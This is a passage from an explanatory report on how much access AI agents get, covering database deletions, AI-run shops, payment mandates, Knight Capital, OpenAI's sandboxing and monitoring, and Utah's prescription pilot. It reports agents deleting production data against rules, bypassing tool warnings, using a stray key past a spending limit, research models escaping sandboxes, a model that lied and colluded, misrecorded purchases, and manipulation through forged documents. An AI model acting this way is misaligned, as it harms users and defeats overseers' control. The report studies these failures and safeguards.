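| Would delayed deletion? | Yes | Probably not | No |
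| Did backups survive? | Yes, but the customer couldn't see them | Yes | Partly |

Delayed deletion would have suited PocketOS particularly well, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes and could have cancelled the deletion. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when a customer deleted them through its website, but not when a program sent the request. It has since extended the delay to requests from programs.

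A delay on deleting volumes doesn't stop an agent from erasing the records inside them. A Railway customer who had erased production tables with a database command asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. The customer was told in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own system. The agent in the July 2026 case erased tables from within the database, and the Replit agent seems to have done something similar.

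A test copy can also be less separate from the original files than it looks. In September 2026, a user told Claude Code to change only a test copy, but a Windows folder link led from that copy to the originals. Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

Backups outside the agent's reach are useful whatever the mistake. William Baude, the University of Chicago professor in Cross's headline, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026 when he asked Claude to renumber pages. He recovered them because Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't touch. But backups only repair the damage afterwards, and only if they are recent and the owner can find them.

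### Instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS's agent deleted a production database despite written safety rules against guessing and against running destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane showed the rules on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. The Replit agent also deleted a production database, despite eleven warnings in capital letters from Lemkin.

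Written rules like these work only if the model recognises that they apply and then follows them, so they are not interlocks. When Crane asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule from Cursor against destructive "git" commands, which change a project's version history. Deleting a volume is far more destructive, but the rule's wording didn't cover it because it isn't a git command.

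If the token had lacked permission to delete volumes, Railway's server would have refused the request whatever the agent had read or assumed, much as an interlocked safety gate cuts a factory robot's power whatever its program is doing. An enforced code freeze would have taken away the Replit agent's write access to the database. Masad promised after the incident to build a planning-only mode, which suggests that Replit had no such control at the time.

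Warnings from software have the same weakness as instructions. When a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block. The message may make a person stop and think, but Madden argues that an agent trying to finish its task will often just add the option. In one case Madden cites, a request involving a single database field ended with 87 deleted tables.

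In response, Prisma removed both the reset command and the shadow database in its latest version, so the agent has no warning to ignore. This would have prevented the July 2026 mistake. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database's password from connecting directly and running any command. A restriction on the credential, unlike one in the tool, applies however the agent connects.

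### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work against destructive commands, and Railway for its tokens, instant deletion and backups. Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an old part of Railway's system. The Daily WTF blames PocketOS as well, for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it, relying on one company for hosting and backups, and not reading the documentation.

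The Daily WTF also points out that Cursor, according to its documentation, requires human approval for actions through outside services only until the user adds them to an allowlist. Crane's account doesn't include PocketOS's approval settings, so it's hard to tell whether Cursor's protection failed or someone had switched it off.

ServiceNow argues that the systems around the model failed, not the model itself. This seems to understate the model's part in the failure. Nobody had requested a deletion, and an agent that had stopped to ask about the login problem would have caused no harm. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers blame the surrounding systems. Madden, who calls such cases tool failures, was promoting a safer version of the tool.

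The agent's "confession" doesn't settle the matter either. Crane treats it as a statement on the record. ServiceNow and The Daily WTF both object that a model can write a plausible explanation from the text in its context, even if that explanation is unrelated to what caused the action. The session log is better evidence because it records which files the agent opened and which commands it sent.

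An incident eleven days earlier weakens Railway's side of the argument. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume through the same type of request and losing production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that such requests deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website. Railway therefore knew about the gap, which could cause data loss whether or not an AI agent made the request.

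Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud companies treat a valid credential as enough proof of intent. A confirmation would also hold up ordinary scripts that run unattended overnight. Railway's 48-hour delay avoids this problem, because the script can carry on while the owner still has time to undo the deletion.

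Large companies have similar disagreements about causes. After a series of outages in early 2026, Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that even its cause was "unrelated to AI", according to Fortune (2026). Amazon pointed to what its own systems had allowed. Both explanations can be true of the same incident if an agent makes a bad choice and a badly designed system lets that choice do a great deal of damage.

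### Why incident reports give no failure rate

These cases show that agents can destroy live data, but not how often they do it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The rate is unknown because nobody has counted the uneventful sessions. It would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million sessions, or about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

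The number of failures is also uncertain. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but many companies would rather not publicise a loss like that, and a developer who restores a test database in five minutes has little reason to mention it.

For the same reason, the incidents can't show which models are more dangerous, or that agents are more dangerous than people. The developer in the July 2026 case complained that weaker models had never wiped the database. That comparison means little unless we know how many sessions those models had run and whether they had the same access. To compare agents fairly with human developers, we would also need to know how often people delete the wrong volume.

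Even without a failure rate, a company can find out whether its own agent could repeat the PocketOS deletion. It can set up a disposable database under the same access rules, send a deletion request with each credential the agent can read, and see whether the server refuses.

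## Agents that spend money

An agent that runs a business can lose money without making a payment. It can price goods below cost, grant refunds or promise things the business can't afford. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, have documented all three in Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude runs a small shop.

### Project Vend

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

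Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so people did the buying. This limited what it could buy, but it had no similar limit on what it could charge or promise.

Claudius lost most of its money on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, then bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into discount codes and free items. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since about 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

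By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent ran a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs counted this as a $49,000 loss, although the agent later asked staff for guidance and cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

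In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a laptop, because a person had to approve the final purchase. This approval step didn't stop the agent from issuing the store credit, because that didn't require a purchase.

### Procedures and extra agents

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025). Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models and given it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list showing what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering.

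Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which Anthropic rated among the most useful changes. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic.

An extra agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so Cash tended to share the weaknesses of the agent it was reviewing. An agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

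These results can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Claudius and Cash still made commitments they should not have made. They were ready to fix a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

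Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system. The journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They also forged a board document suspending Cash's powers, and Cash accepted it.

A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, was harder to fool. In 2026, *Fortune* journalists showed it a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and Vendo refused to act on it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But when dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

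### Wider access before reliable profit

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases.

| Date | What the agents could do | Results by then or soon after |
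|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Run one office shop, with people making the purchases | The shop lost money |
| August 2025 | Run seven machines | No meaningful profit |
| December 2025 | Also sell in New York and London | Few losing weeks, but no reliable profit even on popular items |
| April 2026 | Run a public shop with a card, a $100,000 budget and two staff | $60,000 left by September |
| September 2026 | Run other people's businesses, with access to banking, in a research preview | Too early to tell |

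The agents mostly got wider access before measurements showed that they were succeeding. Anthropic acknowledged this jokingly, writing that a cynic might not think the shop was ready for international expansion. The experiment was meant to expose failures, so expanding before the agents were reliable made some sense. Andon Labs was more cautious about purchases. In August 2025 it planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its controls could withstand manipulation.

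The September balance comes from an SFGate reporter's visit, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers, and revenue far below the cost of running the AI model. But the missing $40,000 is hard to interpret, because rent is $7,500 a month and five months of it would account for $37,500 if it comes out of Luna's budget.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year and are scored on their final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,515 over five runs, while Claude Opus 5 averages about $11,182. But a high balance alone would be a poor threshold for giving an agent real money, because a model can reach it dishonestly. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch summary saying that Opus 5 "lied and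 colluded" its way to what was then the best result.

### Purchases by OpenAI's Dots

Dots are personal agents that work continuously across the apps a user connects and can make purchases on the user's behalf. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give a dot its goals and define what it can do on its own. Users can set Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

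OpenAI has a firmer rule for ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service it added in November. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase, so even a small one needs the user's approval. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with, for example, Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number, and never sees the card details. Card protections for disputed payments still apply.

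To approve a purchase, OpenAI's Wallet requires a face or fingerprint, which a model can't supply. The company's earlier ChatGPT agent was instead trained to ask before buying anything and to refuse banking tasks, an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News. People may still approve purchases out of habit, as many Claude Code users do with commands. But a price and a list of items are much easier to judge than a shell command, and most people make only a few purchases a day.

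OpenAI introduced the Wallet only for US subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan who have a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card, so the December expansion brought dots to many people outside that group. The Wallet also wouldn't handle purchases made with a card saved in a connected shop account. Those would depend on the user's rules, OpenAI's separate check and whatever confirmation the shop requires.

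A fingerprint proves that the user approved the purchase, but not that the seller is honest. Approving purchases one by one also doesn't cap the total. A user who approves ten purchases of $80 has spent $800, perhaps without ever deciding to spend that much.

OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time. For a dot to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale at 3 a.m., the user has to approve the purchase before anyone knows the exact seat or price.

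### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, deals with this problem through mandates, which are digital documents recording what a user has authorised. The user signs a mandate with a secret key, typically held on their phone, and others can verify the signature with a matching public key. Verification fails if anyone later changes the amount or the merchant.

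When the user is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the exact items and price, which commits the merchant to that offer. The user then checks the cart and signs it too. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

When the user is absent, the signature comes first. Suppose someone wants running shoes for no more than $120:

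1. On Monday, the user signs an intent mandate for shoes of a certain size, from either of two named shops, at up to $120. It expires on Friday at midnight.
2. On Wednesday, the agent finds a pair for $110 and shows the mandate to the shop. The shop signs a cart with the item and price.
3. The shop and the payment companies can compare the cart with the mandate. The price is under the limit, the shop is on the list and the mandate hasn't expired, so the payment can go ahead.
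4. If the shop isn't sure that the item fits the request, it can ask for the user to come back and confirm.

An attacker who hijacked the agent on Wednesday couldn't use this mandate to buy a $900 television. The limits hold even if the agent is deceived or mistaken, provided that someone checks them before the payment goes through. In a dispute, the signatures also help show whether the user asked for the wrong thing, the agent exceeded its authority or the merchant changed the offer.

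The attacker could still steer the agent towards terrible shoes at $119. Software can easily compare a price with a limit, but people can disagree about what counts as "comfortable". Someone also has to record when a mandate has been used, or both shops could accept it and the user would end up with two pairs.

### Knight Capital

Trading firms gave software direct access to money long before language models existed. Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker whose automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the router malfunctioned as the market opened, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in an order of October 2013:

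1. Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
2. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
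4. On August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled.
5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers. Power Peg then started on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost the money getting out of these positions. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

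Knight had rolled out the code in stages. But no customer order carried the flag until August 1, so the earlier stages did not test how the router would handle a flagged order.

Knight had also set a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted trades collected, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block would have triggered within about a second, faster than any employee could have reacted. If Knight had then lost the same 7% or so on a $2 million position, the mistake would have cost about $140,000.

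### The limits in Rule 15c3-5

Knight was already legally required to have such a block. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and requires controls that can reject an order before it reaches the market. A broker must block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
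- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders
- orders that would break other rules that apply before a trade.

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions, and review them regularly. Its chief executive must certify them every year. Each broker, not the SEC, sets the dollar limits and has to justify them. In the first case the SEC brought under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

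The rule is based on the assumption that any trading software may fail, so it limits the damage a failure can do. It doesn't require proof that the software is competent before it gets access to the market.

Similar controls are available for AI agents. *Finance for companies that run on agents*, a page on the website of the payments company Ramp, shows an example agent with a budget of $10,000 a week, five approved merchants and human approval for payments above $500. The weekly budget limits the total the agent can spend through payments too small to need approval.

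A limit also has to stop the spending, which Knight's did not. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a similar case. When a user's Codex session ran out of its subscription allowance, the agent found a key in a project file, a stray credential like the one at PocketOS, and wrote scripts that used OpenAI's paid service directly. This cost about $453 in a day and triggered three automatic card recharges. The July bill reached $812.47, although the user had set a limit of $600.

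### What a spending cap leaves out

Knight lost money through one kind of action, trading shares, and one firm could have blocked every trade. Agents in ordinary commerce can lose money in more ways.

AI agents can sell things too cheaply. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long office marketplace in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings and struck 186 deals. Each agent had $100 to spend, which limited how much its owner could overpay but not how little the agent might accept for the owner's belongings.

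Agents can also take on obligations. A cap on payments would have allowed both the $50,000 of store credit and the onion contract, because little or no money was due to leave the business that day. A company can count the full value of a promise against the cap when the agent makes it, or require a person to sign contracts. Some decisions have no obvious dollar value. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a shop worker in August 2026 for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs had made itself the workers' formal employer and guaranteed their pay so that their livelihoods wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement alone.

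A spending cap limits each victim's loss, but it doesn't prevent fraud below the cap. If the limit is $100, a criminal can charge $95. Small losses can also add up to a large total. If a fake shop tricks a million agents into spending $30 each, it collects $30 million without exceeding any user's limit, and many users may not notice.

Rule 15c3-5 addresses a version of this problem by requiring brokers to set a limit for the whole firm as well as for each customer. A company that runs millions of shopping agents could cap their combined spending at a new merchant and pause further payments once they reach the cap. It would then have to determine quickly whether the merchant was fraudulent or had just released a popular game.

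## OpenAI's research models and internet access

An AI model often has access to tools long before its release. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks and rewards its successful attempts, and many of these tasks involve running code or searching for information. The model therefore acts as an agent during training, and takes far too many actions for people to watch each one. Before finishing the model's safety training, the developer has to decide what the model can access.

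OpenAI became much stricter about its research models' internet access in 2026. In July, research models in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI paused work both times and later removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

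### The two pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Work resumed one job at a time. Any job that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and OpenAI redesigned its networks so that breaking into one part would not be enough to reach the internet. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI checked the models' behavior in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

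This demotion was based on the environment a model ran in rather than on its record. OpenAI also restricted models that had nothing to do with the July incident but ran in similar environments. To get access back, researchers mostly had to show that the environment was secure, regardless of how the model had behaved.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires this monitoring for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to other systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls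 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, which is firmer than OpenAI's wording.

The September incident came 23 days after the large run restarted. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and added two independent layers of barriers.

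On October 23, OpenAI said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. They can still practise finding information, but they can't use a stored page to place an order or send a message. Good behaviour in training is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will use the live internet, which it gets at the next stage.

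### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI set out its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. The rules divide a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | What OpenAI checks before the model enters |
|---|---|---|---|
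| Research | Tools in an isolated environment, with no live internet in frontier training | Isolation and monitoring | Security of the environment |
| Staff use | The internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own training, automated filters and monitoring | How the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it |
| Release | Whatever customers connect, within OpenAI's limits | The model's own training, automated filters and later investigations | More safety tests, with outside testing for the most capable models |

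A model's access grows most when OpenAI employees start using it. It can then affect the company's code and the systems the company runs on. Release adds a different danger, because some of the many new users will try to make the model cause harm.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't think it can yet count on training alone to prevent harm. It combines restricted environments, virtual machines that separate each job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. This is a useful test of the barriers, but the next model may be better at attacking them than the models that tested them.

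Before giving staff a new model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade safety and security restrictions, and replays records of past work in Codex to see how it would behave. Employees using Codex generally have to keep its automated reviewer, Auto-review, switched on. OpenAI reviews warnings from staff use when it considers releasing the model, so that use also serves as a trial.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

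OpenAI makes all of these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior people from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that the advisory group may also examine decisions at each of the three stages, though not necessarily all of them. The safety, security and research teams decide whether to pause a job after an alert.

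OpenAI describes the tests but not the scores a model needs. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, refers to predetermined levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. But the framework's risk tiers describe what a model can do in words, without giving those levels, and OpenAI makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

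Companies have good reasons not to rely on a single score. OpenAI's model Astra got 100% on one test of cyber capability, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a newer test. Still, if a company publishes no pass mark, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model passed because it was safer or because the company lowered its standard.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Their work could expose a weak argument for promotion, although the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision with OpenAI's leadership.

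*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and had not yet made one a condition of training because it was still working on the framework.

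A safety case for a training run might have to show that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would stop it in time if it did. OpenAI could support the first claim with the results of attacks on its barriers. The second would need evidence of how long detection, the decision and the halt each take. On September 20, detection was quick but the decision was slow.

### The 35-second halt

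OpenAI can now stop any research job from one place. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops too.

The remaining 35-second delay comes from how the system stores permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Even a delay this short can matter when many agents run together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If each agent acted once every five seconds, together they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt, compared with 18 million in two and a half hours.

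The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. A faster switch would have saved almost no time on September 20 if staff had still taken hours to decide. OpenAI's rule for internet access is therefore more useful than a faster switch. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically while security staff investigate.

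### Reliability and dangerous capability

Deployers usually widen access as reliability rises, but AI labs base their safety policies on how much harm a model could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

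A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the July incident.

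By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement, it called Astra "our most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding security systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. On this evidence, a deployer would have reason to trust Astra with more access, although a model may behave better in a test that it recognises.

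Astra met a reliability test and triggered a capability test at the same time. The two results are compatible because better behaviour lowers the failure rate, while stronger cyber skills raise the harm per failure. Expected harm is the product of the two. Suppose one model oversteps in one of every 100,000 tasks and causes $10,000 of damage each time, so its expected harm is 10 cents a task. If its successor oversteps one-tenth as often but causes $1 million of damage each time, the expected harm rises to $1 a task.

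Safeguards can also become weaker as models become more capable. An interlock, such as a bank's transfer limit, and an isolated environment both fail if the agent can break into the systems that enforce them. OpenAI can't assume its software barriers will keep working as the models inside them get better at finding software flaws.

Reliability doesn't protect against misuse either. A model that follows instructions accurately is more useful to attackers as well as to honest customers, unless it recognises and refuses harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who made ten such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters, monitors accounts and limits who can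 use the strongest cyber capabilities.

The two kinds of threshold also require different evidence. An agent gets wider access by showing that it can do a job safely, but to avoid the stricter rules for a dangerous capability, its developer has to show that it lacks that capability. A successful test proves that a model has a skill, while a failed test may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or that it underperformed. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and applies the stricter rules when it can't rule out a dangerous capability.

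OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on September 3 and to paying users and developers over the following days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially got the model's advanced cyber capabilities, with access for more defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. If attackers have comparable tools, delaying those fixes leaves systems exposed for longer.

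### A waiting period before building the next model

Some laboratory leaders want the law to regulate when a model can help develop its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training.

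A model that writes training code or grades another model's answers could introduce a mistake that its successor inherits. A waiting period would give people time to find the mistake first. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were much shorter. One lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days, and OpenAI began both after something had gone wrong. But a waiting period would not have prevented the July incident, because those models escaped during a test, before anyone had approved them for wider use.

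A waiting period would also be hard to define, because OpenAI's employees use new models on the company's source code, and some of that code trains other models. A laboratory would have to separate ordinary staff work from work on the next model, or keep the stronger model from its engineers until the wait ended. Regulators would also have to set a threshold for "much stronger".

Ninety days produces useful evidence only if people use and study the model during that time. If the model makes a serious mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would expect fewer than one such mistake in 90 days, and would have about a 41% chance of seeing none. A company running 50,000 tasks a day would expect 45. A large company can therefore learn far more than a small one from the same wait.

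This supports part of the objection that such rules favour incumbents. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to follow the rules. A large laboratory can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a start-up with 18 months of cash and nothing else to sell would use up a sixth of that cash during a 90-day wait.

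OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, and eWeek argues that this added cost raises the barrier to entry. However, the article also says monitoring takes a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which doesn't follow from OpenAI's figure. If monitored model use takes up half of a cluster, monitoring it would need about another tenth. The cost also grows with use, so it doesn't fall mainly on small companies. Staffing a security team to answer alerts at any hour is a more serious problem for them, because a company needs those people however few models it trains.

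A waiting period that applies only to models much stronger than those already available could still work against the leading companies, because they would have to wait while competitors catch up. The law could also exempt developers whose models are well below that level. Sacks's objection is stronger against requirements that apply to every developer, whatever its size.

When one company waits voluntarily, its rivals can keep going. On November 30, OpenAI called for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until laboratories agree on both, each could sign up and still decide for itself when to continue.

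## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

OpenAI decides for itself when its models move to the next stage, but in Utah a state regulator decides when an AI that renews prescriptions may work with less supervision. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend specific rules so that a company can test an AI product, signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

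State and federal laws don't technically let an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against Doctronic for these renewals as long as the company keeps to the agreement, but patients can still sue.

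### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, from ibuprofen and vitamin D to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company left out all injectables for safety but hopes to add some once the system has proved safe.

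A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
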